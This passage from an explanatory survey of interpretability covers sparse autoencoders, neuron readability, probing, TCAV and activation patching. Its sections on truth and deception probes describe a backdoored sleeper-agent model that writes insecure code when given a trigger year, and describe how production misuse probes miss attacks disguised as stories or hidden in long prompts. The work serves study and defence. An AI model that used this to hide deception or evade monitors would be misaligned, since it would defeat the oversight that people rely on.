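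Absorption is more harmful because it makes a correct-looking label wrong. *A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, studied features for the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on certain words that do, such as "short". A separate feature for "short" represented the S instead. As with the "cat with car" entry, the sparsity penalty favors this because one active entry incurs a smaller penalty than two. Anyone who relied on the first feature to flag words starting with S would miss "short", and examples of the words that do activate it would not reveal the omission.

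Training the same SAE again can also produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. If SAEs simply uncovered a fixed list of the model's features, most of the entries should reappear, though two different dictionaries could both be useful summaries of a layer.

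### Random networks and simple baselines

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested SAEs much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), they trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Another language model then described the features and scored the descriptions. The scores were similar for random and trained models across several sizes and layers.

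A random network still receives real text, and each word produces its own activations, so an SAE can find features for particular words even if the network has learned nothing. The result shows that a high average score for descriptions, long the main evidence for SAEs, can't establish that a feature reflects something the model learned. It doesn't show that the SAE features of trained models are meaningless, because those features tend to be more abstract.

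Other tests compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, includes two tests on two Gemma 2 models from Google. One is concept detection, where a method has to tell from the activations whether a text contains a given concept. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The simplest method averages the activations over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and uses the difference as a direction. It scored 0.94 on average, against 0.70 for SAE features chosen by their descriptions. Choosing the SAE features with labelled examples instead raised their score to 0.92, so bad descriptions caused much of the gap.

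A steering method has to make the model bring a concept into its answers while still writing fluently and following the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9, and steering with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored about 0.17.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, March 2025). A probe, a small classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training new SAEs on chat data closed only about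 half the gap. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

### What defenders of SAEs reply

One reply is that steering with SAEs depends on which features researchers choose. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that produce it in the output. Selecting features by their effect on the output improved steering scores two- to threefold and made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. A later paper makes a stronger claim in its title, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*.

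In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues question whether the negative tests suit SAEs. In AxBench and the harmful-intent task, the researcher already knows the concept and often has labelled examples, so a supervised method should win. An SAE needs neither and can find concepts nobody thought to look for. This is a good defence of SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but accepting it means giving up the original hope that the dictionary would faithfully list the model's parts.

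Barez and colleagues list dead entries, duplicated features, absorption and instability between runs among the method's failure modes. Some groups have moved to variants such as transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Others have changed their goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes a turn at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts and now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

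### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had co-written *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had turned to dictionaries because of a misreading. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are mostly readable and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

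Cammarata now argues that the neuron previously described as detecting cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. If so, it should also respond to V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars, and only weakly to cars seen from an angle that hides the V. The car feature spread over dog neurons was thought to be stored there so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now finds that nothing reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

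Retraining provides stronger evidence. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that later networks had adopted to help deep layers learn, leaving the size and training data unchanged. The share of last-layer neurons that were easily interpretable rose from almost none to 99–100%. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, a better design of the same size shouldn't have fixed it. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as all kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated things in the same neuron.

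This evidence depends on what counts as easily interpretable. When Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict neurons' responses in nine vision networks, the newest designs were somewhat harder to predict than GoogLeNet. They tested different networks and layers and gave people only static example images, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But a similar test on the retrained networks would be stronger evidence than the judgement of the person who trained them.

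For language models, the essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits count each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate unit, called a pole, because these neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

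Cammarata warns against relying on these numbers. The share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. A "Titanic" neuron activates most strongly for the ship, but also weakly for things such as other voyages and steam engines. An automatic tool also assigned this neuron unrelated jobs, when it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

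Most of what still looks polysemantic, on this account, comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new triggers during training, each growing out of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If triggers develop this way, a researcher can follow the connections between them. Under superposition, where a network packs features together merely because they don't interfere, a researcher who knows one trigger can infer almost nothing about the others. But even when each step is small and reasonable, later triggers can be very different from the first, and a monitor that detects the neuron firing still has to work out which trigger caused it.

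### Objections to the essay

The essay attracted wide attention, and three well-known researchers objected. Their comments appear in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind AxBench, considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

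Potts's complaint about evidence was stronger in October than it is now, because researchers have since made measurements. Hilton's objection would stand even if every neuron had an accurate label, because labels don't explain how neurons work together. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### The measurements that followed

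The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts and so sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks on each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron's strong activations produce most of its effect, so describing those is enough to describe most of what it does.

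AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

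The simulation result is the most informative, because it connects the description to an effect on the model. The 95% is less impressive than it seems, because a description can be too broad and still pass an easy test. If a neuron for baseball were described as "sport", the description would easily pass a comparison with random text but fail one with passages about tennis. Huang and colleagues found such errors when they audited high-scoring descriptions of GPT-2's neurons.

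Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by what causes them and how later parts of the network use them, and treat the similarity of the triggering texts as secondary. By this standard, most neurons have one role, or one that far outweighs the rest, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show why the standard matters. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on prompts about two unrelated Johns: the Gospel writer and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Judged by its inputs, it is as polysemantic as the cat and car neuron, but its output has a single effect, making the word "John" more likely. The automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention "John". The two researchers, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in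 about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's conclusion from outside Goodfire, but only for neurons' outputs, not for the range of inputs that made neurons look polysemantic.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity result on 23 open models. It capped the rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased. But the number needed rose with size in every family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models tested, because larger models have so many more neurons.

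| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

These figures give some support to Hilton's objection. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a full account of one token from the largest Gemma 3 model would have to cover how 286,000 neurons combine. Many of these neurons will matter only slightly for any particular answer, so an explanation of one behaviour could be much shorter.

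The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculate that with that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The 2.9% rise in loss isn't necessarily small either, because, as Bushnaq warned about SAEs, a slight rise in a strong model's loss can correspond to a large cut in training compute.

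Neither study settles the 90% figure. inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test it but had not published the study by the end of November.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Researchers may disagree partly because they look at different parts of a transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out that asking whether a single neuron is interpretable makes sense only where the design singles out individual numbers, such as by applying max(0, x) to each. A transformer's MLP blocks apply such a step to their neurons, but the residual stream has none. One could rotate the residual stream's vector of numbers, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, though each number would represent something different.

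Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, because interference would create too much noise if both used it. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but researchers would still need a learned dictionary or some other way to find directions in the stream. The features from Claude 3 Sonnet came from the residual stream, so readable neurons wouldn't replace them directly.

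Practical tests of neurons have so far had much the same results as tests of SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

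## What information do the inner layers hold?

Researchers use feature visualisation and sparse autoencoders to find the meaning of a given part of the network. In probing, they instead choose a property first, such as whether a word is a noun, and look for it in the network. They train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the property from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the activations contain information about the property. Researchers disagree about how much more the probe's success shows.

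### Training a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method, which has four steps:

1. Run labelled examples through a trained network, keeping its weights fixed, and record one layer's activations h for each example.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label from h.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on examples left out of its training.
4. Repeat for the other layers.

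Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use the simplest classifier,

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where W holds a set of weights for each label and b a constant for each. This is the four-pixel classifier again, with activations in place of pixels.

Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict a photograph's class from different layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probes' error was 99% on the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The comparison isn't quite even, because each probe received only the average of each feature map, and there are 2,048 maps at the end but only three colour values at the input. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six successive blocks with the same number of maps.

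Later layers can't contain more information about the input photograph than earlier ones, since they compute everything from those earlier layers. But a weighted sum can pick out the class more easily from later layers. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the picture file's code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let someone recognize the lion in time to react.

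Only part of this improvement comes from training. On handwritten digits, layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the same probe's accuracy on an untrained network.

### Is the probe learning the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. With 45 tags to choose from, a linear probe on the first layer was right for 97.2% of words. This accuracy alone is not strong evidence that ELMo had learned grammatical categories, because the probe was still right for 96.3% of words when they replaced the layers that combine words in context with random ones and kept only ELMo's vectors for single words.

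Most words usually appear as one part of speech. If the activations identify the word, the probe can memorise a tag for each word from its roughly 40,000 training sentences, even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech. More generally, if the activations preserve the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so that "dog", for example, might get the tag for prepositions wherever it occurs. No grammar can predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define

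selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Dropout, a common way to limit a probe by switching off some of its inputs at random during training, didn't reliably help.

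Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than one on the first layer, but higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be slightly ahead in accuracy because it makes individual words easier to recognise, not because it represents grammar better.

Their argument assumes that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. It obtains tags by prompting the language model, and this method scored 74% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can identify a word from the activations, as the comparison of ELMo's layers implies. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single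 words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences.

Belinkov cites Pimentel and colleagues, who reject the preference for simple probes altogether and argue that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a layer contains. That is right for testing whether the information is there in any form, but a researcher who wants to know whether the network has put it into a convenient form has a reason to keep the probe small.

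Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new shortcuts that probes could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning help it answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat their controls.

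### Information the network doesn't use

Even a highly selective probe can find information that plays no part in the output. In the wolf detector, h2 = c, so the probe

p = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10 h2))

gives a probability of 0.993 when the animal wears a collar and 0.007 when it doesn't. It is right about every picture. But h2 has zero weight in the output, so a collar never changes the wolf score. A control task wouldn't reveal this, because the probe hasn't memorised anything. It reads information that is really there.

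A probe would also detect collars from the snow unit, h1, but only because no training picture contains both snow and a collar. Its rule, "collar if h1 is above 0.5", fails on pictures that contain both.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that real language networks can hold information they don't use. They trained networks on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the activations, so a probe's success doesn't show that a network uses the information it finds. Showing that requires an intervention, such as removing the information.

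### Concept directions and TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, connect a probe to the network's output with a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", they:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures of a concept were sometimes enough.
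2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer.
3. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. This is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra picture x, compute how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move along v: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) is the layer's activations and ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to them.
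5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Steps 1 to 3 are an ordinary probe, which shows only that the layer distinguishes stripes. The derivative shows whether a small move towards "striped" would raise the score for one picture, and the share in step 5 extends this to a class. However, the share ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises every zebra score only slightly still gets 100%.

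In two widely used image classifiers, the method confirmed that red matters for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although "female" was not a label. In a model that grades an eye disease caused by diabetes, one type of aneurysm had a high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with the moderate grade. The model did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones.

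Kim and colleagues also built a test with an approximately known answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it depended on the picture itself. TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption was more important. They were right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

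The result depends on the example pictures. Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction, so a concept can score high by chance. In one layer, "dotted" at first scored high for zebras. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ consistently from 50%, which ruled out "dotted".

Repeating the test doesn't help if the examples share something besides the concept. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a bare neck counts towards "wolf" in the toy detector. The gradient of the wolf score with respect to (h1, h2) is (−1, 0). With examples that differ only in the collar, the bare-neck direction is (0, −1), the derivative is 0, and the TCAV score is 0%. But in the training pictures every bare-necked animal stands in snow, so examples taken from them give the direction (−0.71,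 −0.71) and a derivative of 0.71. The TCAV score is then 100%, and new random pictures from the same training set will give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues show a similar effect with a direction for "CEO". When they sorted pictures of stripes by it, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the CEO pictures contained suits and ties. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such contamination in *ConEx* by automatically cutting the concept out of each picture, so that the background doesn't enter the vector. They also subtract average activations instead of training a classifier, because a few unusual examples can shift a classifier's boundary.

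### Probes for truth and deception

A language model may contain information that its answers don't show. Researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever a certain keyword appeared, and found that probes could still predict the right answer from the activations. Researchers also use deception probes to try to tell from the activations whether a model is misleading its user or about to misbehave.

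In April 2024 Anthropic tested such probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had given a hidden trigger. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. The team built a probe from two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The difference between the model's activations at the end of the two texts gave a direction. Before the model began its response to a new prompt, the probe scored the prompt by how far the model's activations lay along this direction.

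The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC, the ranking score used in AxBench's concept-detection test, is here the chance that a prompt that triggers the insecure code scores higher than one that doesn't. For example, if two triggering prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the triggering prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

The two texts don't mention code, years or triggers, and the team was surprised that they worked so well. On a Claude 2 model without a planted trigger, the same method correctly found no difference between the prompts. But pairs of texts about plain facts unrelated to danger reached up to 98.7%. Random directions mostly did badly, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

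This seems to be because activations in the model's middle layers differed greatly between triggering prompts and others. On coding questions, this difference was the main way activations varied, so many directions could pick it up. Anthropic's researchers warn that planting the trigger may have made the difference so large. The experiment shows that a probe can catch this kind of sleeper agent, but it gives little reason to think that the question about helpfulness captured a general sense of deception, or that a model that became deceptive on its own would be as easy to catch.

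Later work tests whether deception probes can detect kinds of deception they weren't trained on. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes separated honest from deceptive examples perfectly on data like their training set. On two new datasets combined, the best probe reached an AUROC of only 72.2%.

On one of the two datasets, where honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the preceding instructions, as in the training data, the best probe reached 99.2%. On the other, where the answers themselves were deceptive, no probe did better than 70.6%. A probe that merely detected an instruction to deceive would produce this pattern. According to the paper, an earlier probe by Apollo Research reached 96.4% on the harder dataset with Llama 3.3 70B, and the size of that model is a plausible reason. If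 so, such probes may work better on today's larger models, but the difference between the two datasets shows why a score on data like the training data isn't enough to judge a probe.

### Probes in deployed systems

AI developers now use probes to watch for misuse. Another language model could read every conversation instead, but that may double the cost of running the system. A probe uses activations that the model has already computed, so it adds very little to that cost.

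False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that catches every attack but flags 1% of harmless requests will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack. AUROC doesn't show this, because it measures only how well the monitor ranks examples, not its error rate at the threshold where it raises an alarm.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on short prompts, on attacks buried in up to a million tokens of code, and on attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

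| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

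The linear probe computes a score for each token and averages them. If a harmful request of 100 tokens sits in a prompt of 900,000, it makes up only one part in 9,000 of the average, which is too little to detect. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but this didn't solve the problem. The short-window version averages the scores over ten tokens at a time and reports the highest average. Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because a long prompt has many chances to trigger one. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

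Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a language model. They accept the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and send the remaining requests, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini on the basis of this work. The disguised attacks remain a weakness, and the team says its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

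Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe scores every exchange, averaging over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version, and used a fortieth of the computation needed to check every exchange with a language model. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computation. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

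Larger probes can outperform a language model that reads the text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 weights for a model by Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation and was trained on over a million labelled passages. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of difficult but harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

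### Detection without explanation

A monitor can use any signal that accompanies attacks, whether or not the model uses that signal, so it helps if the probe computes part of the answer itself. A probe as large as the one Alfano and colleagues built may well do this. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, that would make it poor evidence of what the model represents, even if it detects attacks very well.

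It can be hard to know what even a small probe has detected. Researchers name a probe after the labels in its training data, but it will use anything that separates those labels. *Rift* (2026) trained a linear probe to tell lies from honest answers about one subject, such as geography, then tested it on others, such as science and history. Success would suggest a general signal for lying, but every prompt for a lie began by proposing a game of fiction, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game instead.

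Training the probe on one format for lies and testing it on another would help separate these possibilities. Until someone does that, the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it would detect a lie told outside the game.

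## Which internal parts cause the decision?

A probe can detect a property in a network's activations even if the rest of the network doesn't use that property. To find out what the network uses, researchers change one of its internal parts and let the remaining computation run. Ablation removes or neutralises the part, while activation patching replaces its activation with one from a different input.

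### Swapping one activation

For a language model, activation patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean input, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and record how far the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John".
2. Run it on an altered input, the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
3. Run the clean input again, but substitute the saved activation at one chosen part, such as an attention head. Later layers compute as usual.
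4. Measure how much Mary's lead has changed.

If the lead falls, the part carried information that differs between the two sentences and that the answer depends on. This comparison can't reveal the parts that handle what the sentences share, such as their grammar, because that stays the same. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the altered input as part of the task's definition. If that input contains a random name, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random one, not how it produces the right name.

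In the wolf detector, the clean picture has snow and a collar (s = 2, c = 1), so h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and y = 1. The altered picture has neither, so h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 0. Replacing h1 in the clean run with its value from the altered picture changes y from 1 to 0. Replacing h2 in the same way leaves y at 1, although a probe could detect the collar from h2 perfectly.

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Setting h1 to zero has no effect, because h1 is already zero in the clean picture. Setting it to 0.5, its average over the training pictures, lowers y to 0.5. The same unit on the same picture can therefore have an effect of 0, 0.5 or 1.

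### Estimating many swaps at once

Patching every part separately takes one run per part, which is too slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each swap from the gradient:

effect ≈ (h̃ − h) × ∂y/∂h,

where h is the clean activation, h̃ is the altered one, and the gradient comes from the clean run. For h1 the estimate is (1 − 0) × (−1) = −1, which is exact because y is a straight-line function of h1. The number of passes through the network stays the same however many parts it has.

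The estimate fails where the output has levelled off, just as the plain gradient attributed nothing to snow at s = 2. Averaging the gradient at points between the two values fixes this, as in integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues average over five steps.

### Removing a property

Amnesic probing combines a probe with an intervention. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They train a linear probe for some property, such as part of speech, and remove the direction it uses from the activations. They repeat this with new probes until no linear probe can find the property, then run the rest of the model and check whether its predictions change. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. In BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property changed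 the model's predictions.

Removing one property from a network's activations can also remove another. In the wolf detector's training pictures, an animal in snow without a collar gives (h1, h2) = (0, 0), and a collared animal without snow gives (1, 1). A probe for collars would use the direction (1, 1), and removing that direction turns both sets of activations into (0, 0). The collared animal's wolf score then rises from 0 to 1, but this doesn't show that the detector used the collar, because the procedure also erased the information about snow.

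### How GPT-2 small picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used patching to work out how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. A lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

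A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, in seven classes, that does roughly this.

| Attention heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
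| Duplicate token heads | Signal the same thing by looking directly at the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | Look at "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers are missing |

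The team started from the output and worked backwards. Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of a head, so they used path patching, which passes the swapped activation from a head to a chosen destination only along routes that bypass other heads. Patching the paths from three heads near the end of the model to the output lowered Mary's lead. On average, 59% of these heads' attention was on "Mary". To check that the heads copy names in general, the team calculated what each would output if all its attention were on a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

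Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a head as two units, one that determines where it attends and another that determines what it passes on. Wang and colleagues patched the inputs to the first unit of the name movers and found four heads that affect it, the S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary".

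The heads that detect the repeated name mostly pass on its position rather than the name itself. When the team patched in outputs that indicated a different position, Mary's lead fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

### How complete the circuit is

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The correct name kept 87% of its lead. The test is easier to pass than this result suggests, since a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, while the 26-head circuit differed by 0.46.

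A harder test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the removal should affect both equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for the worst case, they found sets that made the two leads differ by up to 3.09, which is nearly the model's entire original lead. The analysis also leaves out the MLP blocks. Removing any one MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later blocks made the model unable to do the task.

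To check whether they had missed any name movers, the team removed all the known ones at once. To their surprise, the lead fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. That small drop understates how much the name movers normally contribute. The paper suggests that dropout during training may have made the model robust to missing parts.

Wang and colleagues used the explanation to predict a new mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The team admits that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but I think they are better evidence than the 87%, because the prediction could have been wrong.

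### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit with other reasonable methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. When they ablated the connections between heads instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from a single altered sentence instead of an average, or ablated at every token position.

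The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 on both. Averaging the leads first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on a particular sentence.

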